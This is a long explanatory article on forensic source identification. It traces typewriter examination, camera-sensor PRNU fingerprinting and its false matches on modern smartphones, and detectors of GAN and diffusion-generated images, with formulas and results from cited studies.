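Nobody built the two perfect machines that Osborn had imagined. New typewriters removed some artifacts, but examiners found others in the ribbon, the plating of the type ball or a chipped plastic print wheel. The field shrank because offices replaced typewriters with computers and printers. Experts on bent typebars could still compare typewritten pages, but that skill didn't apply to laser prints, which are made without typebars.

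Because some old typewriters survived and people still disputed old papers, SWGDOC was still publishing instructions in 2013 for taking samples from a manual machine with light, medium and heavy keystrokes. By then examiners also had to check whether text that looked typed had come from a typewriter, since a computer can imitate typing with a font copied from one. Peter Tytell's family had closed its repair shop a few years before the Killian affair, but he kept many of the machines, along with the parts and manuals, for his work on disputed documents.

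## Camera sensor noise, 2006 to 2026

A digital camera marks its pictures from the first day of use, whereas a typewriter became easier to identify as it wore down. The mark comes from the sensor, the chip that records the image, because no two of its millions of pixels respond to light in exactly the same way. Jessica Fridrich, an engineer at Binghamton University, gave the news site Innovation Trail the example of a pixel that always reads 2% higher than its neighbour because it is 2% larger. Camera makers know about these flaws but don't bother to remove them because they are so small.

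Engineers call the fixed pattern of these differences photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. The tutorial *Digital image forensics* describes it as an unintentional watermark that survives compression and filtering. According to *Forensic Camera Identification* (Martin, Maxion and Newman, 2024), researchers had earlier tried to identify cameras by the faint signal that a sensor produces in the dark, but this worked only for very dark scenes. PRNU appears in ordinary light because a more sensitive pixel gives a higher reading for the same light.

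Fridrich and two colleagues, Jan Lukáš and Miroslav Goljan, had criminal cases in mind, especially those involving images of child abuse. Fridrich told Binghamton University's news service that defendants often claim the pictures did not come from their camera or do not show real children. A match with the defendant's camera would weaken both claims.

### Estimating a camera's fingerprint

The method starts from a simple model of what each pixel records, which Kirchner (2022) sets out in *Sensor Fingerprints*:

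I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

I is the recorded brightness, I₀ is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, and K is the pixel's own error, which is 0.02 in Fridrich's example. Θ is all other noise, most of which changes from one photograph to the next. The camera's fingerprint is the set of K values for all its pixels.

Nobody can observe I₀, so an examiner estimates it by running the photograph through a denoising filter F, which smooths away fine grain. Subtracting the smoothed copy leaves a residual:

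W = I − F(I)

Farid's demonstration with the two dogs began in the same way. The residual contains the PRNU, but also random noise and bits of the scene that the filter mistook for grain, mostly around edges and textures. These drown out the fingerprint in any one photograph. The examiner therefore collects a number of photographs from the same camera, often 20 to 30, and combines their residuals pixel by pixel:

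K̂ = (W₁I₁ + W₂I₂ + … + WₙIₙ) / (I₁² + I₂² + … + Iₙ²)

K̂, the estimate of K, is a weighted average in which bright readings count for more because PRNU grows with the light. Suppose a pixel with a K of 0.02 records brightnesses of 200, 100 and 50 in three photographs. PRNU alone would leave residuals of about 4, 2 and 1, but noise changes them to 5, 1 and 0. Dividing each residual by its brightness and taking a plain average gives 0.012. The weighted average gives 1,100 / 52,500, or 0.021, because the darkest photograph has little weight.

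Pictures of a blank, evenly lit surface work best because they contain no scene to leak into the residual. The examiner then cleans the estimate of non-unique artifacts, which are patterns that many cameras share and that can be mistaken for one camera's own. They arise because sensors record colour through a regular grid of tiny filters and JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks. Subtracting the average of each column and each row, then applying a further filter, removes much of them.

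### Comparing a photograph with a fingerprint

To test a questioned photograph, the examiner extracts its residual W and compares it with K̂ × I, the pattern that the camera should have left in that particular scene. The comparison uses the correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated patterns. Software computes ρ for every shift s of one pattern against the other. If the camera took the photograph, ρ has a sharp peak at the shift where the pixels line up, which also lets the test cope with cropping. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures how far that peak stands out:

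PCE = ρ(peak)² / (average of ρ(s)² over all shifts away from the peak)

The average leaves out a small area around the peak, commonly 11 by 11 pixels. Under the usual rule, a PCE above 60 counts as a match.

The correlations are tiny. In a 12-megapixel photograph, two unrelated random patterns typically have a correlation of about 0.0003, which is one divided by the square root of the number of pixels. A PCE of 60 means the peak is √60, or about 7.7, times as high, which is about 0.002. The evidence comes from adding up slight agreements across the whole picture, so small or heavily compressed copies are harder to match.

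Examiners can also test a picture one small window at a time to find pasted material, which lacks the fingerprint found in the rest of the picture. The test is less useful for deciding whether a whole picture came from a generator, because a generated picture should match no camera, but neither will a genuine photograph if nobody has the camera that took it.

### From nine cameras to the courtroom

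In *Determining digital image origin using sensor imperfections* (2005), Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan correctly identified which of nine cameras took each of several thousand images. Their *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise* (2006) used about 320 images from nine cameras to estimate error rates and see how compression and similar processing changed them. The 2005 set included only two cameras of the same model, so a trace shared by a whole model could have caused confusion only between those two.

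*Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) reported a much larger test, using 1,053,580 Flickr pictures from 6,896 cameras of about 150 models. With the threshold at 60, the method attributed 97.62% of pictures to the right camera and had an FPR of 0.0024%, or 2.4 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, so its edge was about 0.976.

That FPR was measured, unlike Osborn's odds for typewriters, and here too measurement differs greatly from theory. If chance correlations follow a bell curve, unrelated patterns should produce a PCE above 60 about five times in a thousand trillion comparisons. The measured rate of 2.4 in 100,000 was billions of times higher, though still low enough that the difference hardly mattered. Chance can't account for a rate that high, so most of the false matches presumably had some other cause, such as a shared artifact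 or one camera used by two Flickr accounts.

Goljan and colleagues hoped that investigators would rely on the study in court. US federal judges decide whether to admit a scientific method partly by asking whether anyone has tested it and whether it has a known error rate, although they treat these criteria as guidelines. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025), a guide by American practitioners, advises image examiners to expect a question about the error rate. PRNU had a known error rate. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2021) gives United States v. Railey, a 2011 case in the federal court for southern Alabama, as its example of PRNU used in evidence. PRNU does not seem to have become routine in American courtrooms, though. The six cases that SWGDE lists in support of authenticating images all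 concern metadata, the information that a camera or program writes into the file.

An error rate applies only to pictures like those in the test. Flickr users mostly upload their best photographs, so the 2009 set contained very few badly exposed ones. Martin and colleagues used 8,400 pictures from 28 smartphones to fill this gap. A third were normally exposed, a third too dark and a third too bright. They built the fingerprints from normally exposed pictures, as an examiner with the suspect's phone could do, and kept the threshold at 60.

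| Questioned pictures | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal exposure | 100% | 0.08% |
| Too bright | 82.9% | 0.02% |
| Too dark | 85.7% | 0.54% |

Martin and colleagues consider the first row consistent with the 2009 results, but its FPR is more than 30 times as high. The drop in TPR for dark pictures came entirely from the four Google Pixel 2s among the 28 phones. The method missed nearly all of their dark pictures and none from the other phones. The suspected cause is Google's image processing, which the company does not disclose.

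Including dark pictures when building the fingerprints raised the true positive rate for dark pictures to 99.99%, but it also raised the false positive rate to nearly 16%, so an examiner could hardly use the method against a defendant.

### False matches on newer phones

PRNU requires each pixel in the final picture to correspond to one place on the sensor. Cameras increasingly break this link. Lens correction bends the image to straighten curved lines, video stabilisation moves frames around, and high dynamic range (HDR) mode aligns parts of several exposures before merging them. If the examiner doesn't reverse these changes, the patterns no longer overlap and the method misses a true match. Until about 2020, researchers therefore worried mainly about misses, and a high score still seemed to be strong evidence.

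Iuliani and colleagues tested that assumption on more than 33,000 Flickr pictures from 45 smartphone and 25 camera models, most of them recent. They built a fingerprint for each user from 20 to 35 pictures, then compared it with other pictures by the same user and with pictures that other people had taken with the same model. Among the pictures by other people, any PCE above 60 was a false match. The table gives some of the phone results.

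| Phone | Picture size | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 8 | 12 megapixels | 0.2% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S8 | 12 megapixels | 0.3% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 | 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei P20 Pro | 10 megapixels | 28.6% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro | 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro | 40 megapixels | 0% |

The P20 Pro figure comes from only two people's phones, so it is a rough estimate. But the problem was large and affected phones from more than one maker. Suppose police compare a photograph with ten Galaxy S10s, none of which took it. At an FPR of 18.1%, they would get 1.8 false matches on average. At the 2009 rate, they would get one false match in about 4,000 such searches.

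Some of these matches might have been correct, because two Flickr accounts could have belonged to the same person. Iuliani and colleagues checked location tags for the iPhone 11 Pro and the Galaxy S10e and found that the matching pictures were taken far apart. One Fujifilm model records the camera's serial number in each file, which confirmed that users of that model had different cameras.

The false matches came from patterns that the phones' software adds. Modern phones combine neighbouring pixels, merge exposures and use AI to improve the result. When every phone of one model runs the same software, it can leave the same faint pattern in all their pictures. Averaging keeps this pattern in the fingerprint because, like PRNU, it repeats from photograph to photograph. The standard cleaning step targets older patterns, such as colour grids and JPEG blocks, and does not remove this one. A class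 characteristic is then mistaken for an individual one, much as the damage from reversed Smith Corona printwheels could be.

The pattern was hard to trace to one feature. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most of the falsely matching pictures used Portrait mode, in which software blurs the background. Huawei's Mate 20 Pro had no false matches at full resolution, which suggested that combining pixels was a likely cause, but the P30 Lite also combines pixels and had almost none at any resolution. Iuliani and colleagues found nothing unusual in the Galaxy S10e's pictures or their metadata.

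### Why a higher threshold does not help

Raising the threshold removes false matches without losing true ones only when wrong cameras score lower than the right one. For the affected models, Iuliani and colleagues found that wrong cameras often scored well above the median for right ones, so a threshold high enough to exclude those scores would discard more than half of the true matches. They also doubted that testing more phones of the same model would yield a reliable threshold. A PCE threshold of 60 guards against chance agreement between random patterns, but the agreement between two phones with the same software pattern is not due to chance.

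Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, isolated one such pattern in the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+. It repeats diagonally, at multiples of 60 pixels in one direction and 65 in the other. A fingerprint from one S10 gave scores above 60 for most pictures from any of these phones, so it could not even distinguish an S9 from an S10. The American versions, which use a different chip, did not have this pattern. The earlier Flickr test found no false matches, but its S9s were American, so that result does not apply to international S9s.

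The pattern also appeared in pictures from both the main camera and the telephoto camera of one S10. The two cameras have separate sensors and therefore different PRNU, so the pattern must come from later processing. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues then used the phone's professional mode, which saves raw sensor data and skips most of that processing. The fingerprint from raw pictures had no diagonal pattern. At the usual threshold of 60, this fingerprint correctly matched 94% of ordinary processed pictures from the same camera and produced no false matches with other S10s or the phone's telephoto camera. The pictures it missed were HDR.

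This is good evidence that the PRNU was still in the ordinary pictures, beneath a stronger pattern. But the test used very few phones, and an examiner needs the original phone to take the raw pictures. Samsung's cheaper Galaxy A5 series, from the A53 to the A56 of 2025, cannot save raw data. Most of the scores for those models were above 10,000, whether or not the phone was the right one.

### Subtracting the score of sibling phones

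Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tried a remedy that does not require anyone to know what the shared pattern looks like. They compare the questioned picture with the candidate phone and with other phones of the same model and software version. The adjusted score is

adjusted score = PCE with the candidate − average PCE with the other phones

A shared pattern raises all of these scores by a similar amount, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. Suppose an examiner has four identical phones, A to D. A picture taken by A scores 700 with A and an average of 500 with the other three. A picture taken by B scores 1,400 with A, 1,650 with B, 1,420 with C and 1,430 with D. Before subtraction, A appears to match B's picture better than its own. After subtraction, A scores 200 for its own picture and −100 for B's.

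Loison and colleagues collected 40 pictures from each of 30 recent phones, using half to build each phone's fingerprint and half for testing. They sorted the phones into eight groups, so that phones in the same group shared a model and software, and set each group's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%.

| Group | Phones | PCE threshold for 5% FPR | TPR, ordinary score | TPR, adjusted score |
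|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 1,527 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 314 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 213 | 32.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 2,051 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, first version | 5 | 1,117 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, second version | 3 | 1,802 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
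| Galaxy S25 Ultra, third version | 2 | 719 | 47.5% | 70.0% |

A threshold of 60 gives little protection on these phones, as the third column shows. The results also support the earlier point about raising the threshold, because most TPRs were about half or lower even at thresholds in the hundreds or thousands. The adjusted score improved the results for every group, but by very different amounts. On iOS 26.1, the number of correctly matched pictures rose from 9 to 75 of 80. For the first version of the Galaxy S25 Ultra, it rose only from 30 to 44 of 100.

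An FPR of 5% is about 2,000 times the rate measured in 2009, and Loison and colleagues say it is too high for forensic work. They used it anyway because the groups were too small to measure a lower rate reliably. Some groups had as few as 40 wrong comparisons, and none had more than six phones.

Loison and colleagues also assume that the phone that took the picture is among the candidates. That phone usually scores highest, so it raises the average that the method subtracts from each wrong phone's score, which lowers the wrong phones' final scores. In the example above, phone A scored −100 for B's picture. If investigators had never found B, the average of C and D would be 1,425, and A would score −25. With a little more noise, it could score above zero. An innocent suspect is in this position when their phone is the same model as the culprit's and the culprit's phone is missing. The published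 FPR therefore probably understates the risk in such a case. One possible solution, which Loison and colleagues leave for later work, is to use a fixed set of reference phones known not to belong to any suspect.

Loison and colleagues conclude that the shared pattern masks the sensor's signal without erasing it, and the raw-picture test on the S10 supports this. Most of the loss on the iPhone 17 Pro Max therefore came from the scoring method, a fault comparable to staleness in a detector of generated images. At an FPR of 5%, a better scoring method raised the edge on iOS 26.1 from 0.06 to 0.89. The edge of 0.39 on the weakest Samsung group is harder to interpret. Its phones may preserve less of the PRNU, which would be shrinkage, or five phones may be too few to estimate the shared pattern well.

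The direction of the error matters to anyone who relies on a fixed threshold. A stale detector of generated images mostly misses fakes, and its FPR stays the same. On phones with a shared pattern, the method instead began to match photographs to other people's phones. The right phone still scored above 60, so an examiner who checked only for missed matches would not have noticed the problem. The false matches arose because phone makers had changed how they process genuine photographs. Some of that processing now uses AI, which also makes it less clear what counts as a real photograph.

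## The first generated images, 2018 to 2022

A generated image does not come from a camera sensor, so it carries no PRNU. But a generator makes all its images with the same series of calculations, and from 2018 on researchers found that these calculations leave their own pattern.

Most of the generators they studied were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator estimates how likely each image in a mix of real photographs and generated images is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart better, and the generator to make them harder to tell apart.

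A GAN's generator is trained against a discriminator, which is itself a detector. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, shows that with enough capacity the generator would reproduce the distribution of its training data, so no detector could do better than chance. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), this proof does not apply to real GANs, because it assumes that training can directly change what the networks compute, whereas in practice training only adjusts their parameters.

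### Why enlarging a grid leaves a pattern

A GAN builds an image by enlarging a small grid. Nvidia's StyleGAN, for example, starts with 4 by 4 cells and doubles the width and height eight times to reach 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) showed that the two most common ways of doubling a grid both amount to inserting a zero after every value and then running a filter that fills the gaps from neighbouring values.

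Take a row of four pixels with the values 10, 12, 14 and 12, which form one gentle wave. A Fourier transform gives a strength of 48 at frequency 0, which is the sum of the values, and 4 at frequency 1, the wave that fits into the row once. The next table shows four ways of stretching the row to eight pixels. Frequency 4 is the finest pattern that eight pixels can hold, with every second pixel brighter. (Frequencies 5 to 7 mirror 3 to 1.)

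| Method | Eight pixels | Freq. 0 | Freq. 1 | Freq. 2 | Freq. 3 | Freq. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert zeros | 10, 0, 12, 0, 14, 0, 12, 0 | 48 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 48 |
| Copy each pixel | 10, 10, 12, 12, 14, 14, 12, 12 | 96 | 7.4 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Average the neighbours | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 13, 12, 11 | 96 | 6.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Perfectly smooth wave | 10, 10.6, 12, 13.4, 14, 13.4, 12, 10.6 | 96 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

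Inserting zeros repeats the spectrum of the short row, so the peak of 48 appears again at frequency 4. Copying pixels removes that peak but leaves a strength of 3.1 at frequency 3, where a smooth wave has none. Averaging cuts this to 1.2, but it also weakens the real wave from 8 to 6.8, slightly blurring the row. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter strong enough to remove the repeated spectrum can blur the picture so much that it is easy to recognise as fake.

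Some GANs learn the filter during training, and a learned filter need not be smooth. If part of the peak at frequency 4 survives the filter, the next doubling stretches the pattern so that it repeats every four pixels instead of every two. Its peaks then lie one quarter and three quarters of the way along the new spectrum. Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at these places in the spectrum of a face from a GAN with two doubling layers. Because a picture has two dimensions, the spots form a grid.

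The strongest patterns were visible as a checkerboard. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, removed them by resizing the grid in an ordinary way before applying a learned filter. Many later GANs used this design, which improved the pictures but left traces in their frequency spectrum.

### The camera method applied to generators

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, adapted a procedure from camera identification. They averaged the residuals of images from each of two GANs, one that turned oranges into apples and one that generated images of kitchens, without the brightness weighting used for cameras. With a few images the average was mostly noise, but by 512 it had settled into a stable, nearly periodic pattern, which served as the GAN's fingerprint. Correlation with each GAN's fingerprint separated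 its new images from the other's, with AUCs of 0.990 and 0.998.

A larger test used 22 sets of images, 20 from three GAN designs and two from Nikon cameras. Marra and colleagues assigned each test image to the set with the closest fingerprint and were right 90.3% of the time, against about 4.5% for random guessing. Mild JPEG compression lowered this only to 90.1%. Most of the errors involved two sets from StarGAN, which uses a single generator for several tasks.

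GANs of the same design left different fingerprints when trained on different pictures, although these fingerprints were somewhat similar. A fingerprint therefore identified a particular trained model. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) also found stable, distinct fingerprints, using a trained classifier. According to *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026), researchers in 2021 put artificial fingerprints into training data so that the generator reproduced them in its images. These fingerprints were deliberate marks, like the yellow dots of colour printers.

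All 22 sources were known in advance, but the source of a suspicious picture online rarely is. Marra and colleagues noted that a detector trained on one GAN did much worse on images from another. A general detector would need some trace that all generators share.

### One detector for many generators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for such a trace in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019). Nearly all image generators of the time were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process images with small sliding filters. They trained a standard image classifier on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 images from a single generator, ProGAN, then tested it on ProGAN and ten other generators.

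They also blurred or compressed some of the training images at random, to imitate what happens to pictures online. The table compares training on unaltered images with training in which each image had a 50% chance of being blurred and a 50% chance of JPEG compression. The scores are average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged images that are AI-generated, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

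| Generator | What it does | Unaltered training images | Blur and compression in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Draws objects and scenes | 100 | 100 |
| StyleGAN | Draws objects and scenes | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| BigGAN | Draws objects of a chosen class | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| CycleGAN | Turns horses into zebras, and similar | 84.0 | 96.8 |
| StarGAN | Changes faces | 100 | 95.4 |
| GauGAN | Turns a labelled sketch into a scene | 67.0 | 98.1 |
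| CRN | Turns a labelled map into a street | 93.5 | 98.9 |
| IMLE | Turns a labelled map into a street | 90.3 | 99.5 |
| SITD | Brightens dark photographs | 96.2 | 92.7 |
| SAN | Sharpens small photographs | 93.6 | 63.9 |
| DeepFake | Swaps faces in video | 98.2 | 66.3 |
| Average | | 90.1 | 90.8 |

The average score hardly changed, but scores for individual generators changed a lot. Blur and compression destroy fine detail, so a classifier trained on altered images also has to use coarser traces, and those were the traces that carried over to GauGAN and BigGAN. SAN starts from a real photograph and adds only fine detail, so the same training lowered its score. Altering the images with a probability of 10% instead of 50% was a compromise, with an average score of 92.6.

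Nvidia released StyleGAN2 while Wang and colleagues were finishing the paper. The ProGAN detector scored 99.1 on its images without retraining. Wang and colleagues concluded that CNN-generated images might share systematic flaws, and that a detector trained on current generators could work on future ones if they had similar building blocks.

The proviso mattered, and so did the choice of score. Average precision, like the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. At the threshold from training, accuracy was 87.1% on StyleGAN, 70.2% on BigGAN and 50.5% on SAN. When half of the images are fake, accuracy equals (1 + edge) / 2, so the edges were 0.74, 0.40 and 0.01. On 2,000 faces from a website that mixed real and StyleGAN portraits, the edge was 0.67, and resizing the images lowered it to 0.50.

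Wang and colleagues noted that no GAN's generator had yet beaten its discriminator, and warned that generated images might become indistinguishable from photographs if training ever ran to completion. Their detector also did no better than chance on faces altered in Photoshop. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020), a study by the University of Amsterdam and the Dutch police, Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring concluded that such detectors were not yet robust enough for real use.

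Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, linked the shared flaw to upsampling. They found grid-like patterns in the average spectrum of images from every GAN they examined. On 10,000 test images, half of them StyleGAN faces and half real portraits, a linear classifier was right 75.8% of the time using pixel values and 100% of the time using the strengths of the frequencies.

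They then trained three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms, changing only the filter used for enlarging. The linear classifier's accuracy was 98.2% with plain copying, 86.0% with StyleGAN's usual filter and 84.2% with a wider filter. A small neural network was right every time on all three. Better filters therefore made the trace harder for the linear classifier to find but did not remove it.

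Frank and colleagues argued that their method would remain usable because all GANs of the time had to map a small space to a large one. They had tried to train GANs to produce natural spectra, but the correction either had no effect or made training collapse. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a similar correction by Durall and colleagues, who added a penalty for unnatural spectra to the generator's training. Blurring, an ordinary form of processing, lowered the accuracy of Frank and colleagues' network to 61%, but training on blurred pictures brought it back to 94%. Other researchers soon showed that someone could deliberately evade the classifier.

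### Repairs for the sake of quality

Developers meanwhile removed several artifacts because they spoiled the pictures. Many StyleGAN images contained blobs that looked like water droplets. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* that the droplet was present inside the network for practically every image, even when it was hard to see in the finished picture. They blamed a step that rescales each internal grid of values by its own average and spread, which erases information about how strong one grid is compared with another. The droplet was a single huge spike that dominated the average and spread, so the rest of the grid could keep a strength that it would otherwise lose.

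StyleGAN2 replaced this step with one that adjusts the filters based on the values they are expected to produce, and the droplets disappeared. Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common quality score where lower is better, only fell from 4.40 to 4.39. All the changes in StyleGAN2 together lowered it to 2.84. A detector that looked for droplets would have been useless on StyleGAN2, but the ProGAN detector still worked. StyleGAN2 images were also easier to attribute to their source than StyleGAN images, because it was easier to find an input that made the network reproduce a given image.

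StyleGAN2 had another fault. When a generated animal's head moved, its fur tended to stay at the same pixel positions. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced this to patterns left over when the network enlarges its pixel grid. After pixels are copied to enlarge a 4 by 4 grid to 8 by 8, the network can distinguish odd pixels from even ones. This happens at every doubling, so the network can compute a pixel's absolute position and tie texture to that position.

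Ordinary filters were too weak to prevent this, because training amplified whatever they let through. StyleGAN3 needed filters that weaken the unwanted frequencies by more than 100 decibels, a factor of 100,000. It matched StyleGAN2's quality score but ran slightly slower. Its filters repaired upsampling much more thoroughly than the fixes Frank and colleagues had tested. Nvidia made the change to improve quality, because it wanted a generator better suited to video and animation.

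StyleGAN3 images still contained artifacts, some of them new. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports bands in the skin, which StyleGAN2 samples lack, in nearly every StyleGAN3 picture that Nvidia selected. It also reports nearly hexagonal patterns in a pair of glasses.

Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, tested two ProGAN-trained detectors on images from StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. One, following Zhang and colleagues, used only the spectrum. Its AUC fell from 0.72 on StyleGAN2 to 0.044 on StyleGAN3, so it nearly always rated real photographs as more likely to be fake than the StyleGAN3 images. The other, a neural network from 2021 that keeps images at full resolution in its first layers, had an AUC of 0.999 on StyleGAN2 and 0.995 on StyleGAN3. This test was too easy because the real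 photographs were JPEG files and the generated images had never been compressed. After Corvi and colleagues resized and compressed all the images, the second detector's AUC was still about 0.94 on both generators, but its accuracy with a fixed threshold was only 63% on StyleGAN2 and 58% on StyleGAN3.

### The first diffusion images

The next generators after GANs were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (Ricker, Damm and colleagues, 2022) compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on the same set of bedroom photographs, and also tested some popular text-to-image models. The table gives the TPR of two detectors trained on ProGAN images, at an FPR of 1%. Random guessing would give a TPR of 1%.

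| Source of the images | Wang and colleagues' detector | Neural network from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Five GANs, average | 74.3% | 99.7% |
| Five diffusion models, average | 9.0% | 25.7% |
| LDM (latent diffusion) | 7.4% | 42.1% |
| ADM | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The better detector's edge fell from 0.987 on GANs to 0.247 on the five diffusion models, and to almost nothing on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Its average AUC on those five models was still 0.914, even though it caught few fakes at a tolerable false positive rate.

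Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, showed why Wang and colleagues' detector failed on images from diffusion models. It flagged 3.05% of latent diffusion images and 4.67% of images from a guided diffusion model, but correctly labelled more than 99% of the real photographs. Ojha and colleagues concluded that the classifier had learned to recognise the traces of GANs and put everything else in the "real" class, which they called a sink class.

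To separate staleness from shrinkage, Ricker and colleagues then retrained Wang and colleagues' design from scratch on each of the ten generators. Each detector was nearly perfect on its own generator, and the one trained only on ADM images caught more than 90% of the images from each of the other four diffusion models. Most of the lost edge was therefore due to staleness. However, this result is a best case, because all the images showed bedrooms and each detector had 78,000 training images.

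There were also signs that diffusion images contained fewer detectable artifacts. Their average spectra lacked the grid pattern of GAN images, except for LDM, which uses a GAN-like component to produce the final picture. A simple linear classifier did worse on diffusion images than on GAN images, and compression and blurring impaired detection more. But Ricker and colleagues found another trace in diffusion images, which had too little of the finest detail, whereas most GAN images had too much. They attribute the shortage to the training objective, which gives relatively little weight to the last steps of noise removal, where the finest detail appears.

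They also found that detectors transferred better from diffusion models to GANs than the reverse. A detector trained on all five GANs caught 26% of diffusion images, while one trained on all five diffusion models caught 94% of GAN images. They suggest that GAN traces are so conspicuous that a classifier trained on them learns nothing else, while one trained on diffusion images learns traces common to both. Ojha and colleagues got a different result when they trained the same kind of classifier on images from a latent diffusion model (LDM). Its average precision on GANs was only 60. The disagreement may come from the training data, since Ojha and colleagues used only one diffusion model, and LDM is the one that leaves its own grid pattern in images.

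Corvi and colleagues give more reason to doubt that findings from one diffusion model apply to others. They retrained the 2021 neural network on latent diffusion images and tested it on resized and compressed pictures. Its accuracy was 99.7% on Stable Diffusion, which is closely related to latent diffusion, but only 50.4% on DALL·E 2 and 52.9% on ADM, whose spectral peaks were much weaker. A badly placed threshold caused part of this failure. When they averaged this detector's scores with those of the ProGAN version and reset the threshold using just two real and two generated images per generator, average accuracy over all 12 generators rose from 64.5% to 87.8%, but accuracy was still only 67% on DALL·E 2 and 71% on ADM.

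Ojha and colleagues tried to avoid the sink class by not training a network to tell real from fake. Instead, they used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each image into a list of 768 numbers. They then checked whether a new image's numbers were closer to those of a real photograph or of a ProGAN image. On diffusion models and a small copy of DALL·E, accuracy was 82–84%, compared with 53–58% for versions of the older detector. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average of 97.3% on the same collection of generators, for a newer detector that had also seen fakes only from ProGAN. The early diffusion images in that collection have not changed since 2022, which means that much of the evidence the first detectors missed was already in the images.

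## Image generators and their detectors since 2022

Most of the popular image generators released since 2022 generate a compressed version of a picture and turn it into pixels only at the end. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, and the FLUX models from the German company Black Forest Labs both use this method, called latent diffusion. It brings back a step that helped detectors spot GAN images, in which a network turns a small grid into a large picture.

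### How a compressed picture becomes pixels

Latent diffusion combines two networks. The first is an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and whose decoder turns that grid back into a picture. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture, which takes 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 16,384 in all.

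The second network is a diffusion model that removes noise from such grids instead of from pixels, guided by the user's text. The decoder then produces the pixels. It outputs 48 numbers for each number it receives, so it generates much of the fine texture itself.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, argue that a generator's final component is a good place to look for artifacts, since many otherwise different generators share the same one. They sorted 21 widely used generators into four groups by this component.

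| Final component | What it starts from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder of an autoencoder | A small grid of continuous numbers | Stable Diffusion, FLUX, HiDream |
| De-tokenizer | Entries from a fixed list of picture fragments | Emu 3, LlamaGen, Infinity |
| Diffusion denoiser | A noisy or low-resolution picture | GLIDE, PixelFlow |
| Single-stage generator | Random noise | GigaGAN, JetFormer |

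To test the idea, Liu and colleagues needed pictures that carried only the trace of the final component. They passed real photographs through an encoder and then the matching decoder, with no diffusion model in between. Each copy shows the same scene as its original, so a detector that learns to tell them apart can't rely on subject matter. They made such copies with an autoencoder and a de-tokenizer, made others with a diffusion model that enlarges small pictures, and picked 100 of each kind.

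The detector is built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network that Meta trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. After training with those 300 copies, the detector averaged 98.83% accuracy on 22 sets of images from generators not used in its training.

This is good evidence that a final component leaves a usable trace, because the detector had little else to learn from. But *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the stronger claim that the final component determines how easy a generator is to detect. Its dataset has 1.43 million images, some genuine and the rest from 42 generators. Two of these generators, Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, use the same autoencoder as FLUX.1-dev, yet detectors trained on REALIS had more trouble with both than with FLUX.1-dev.

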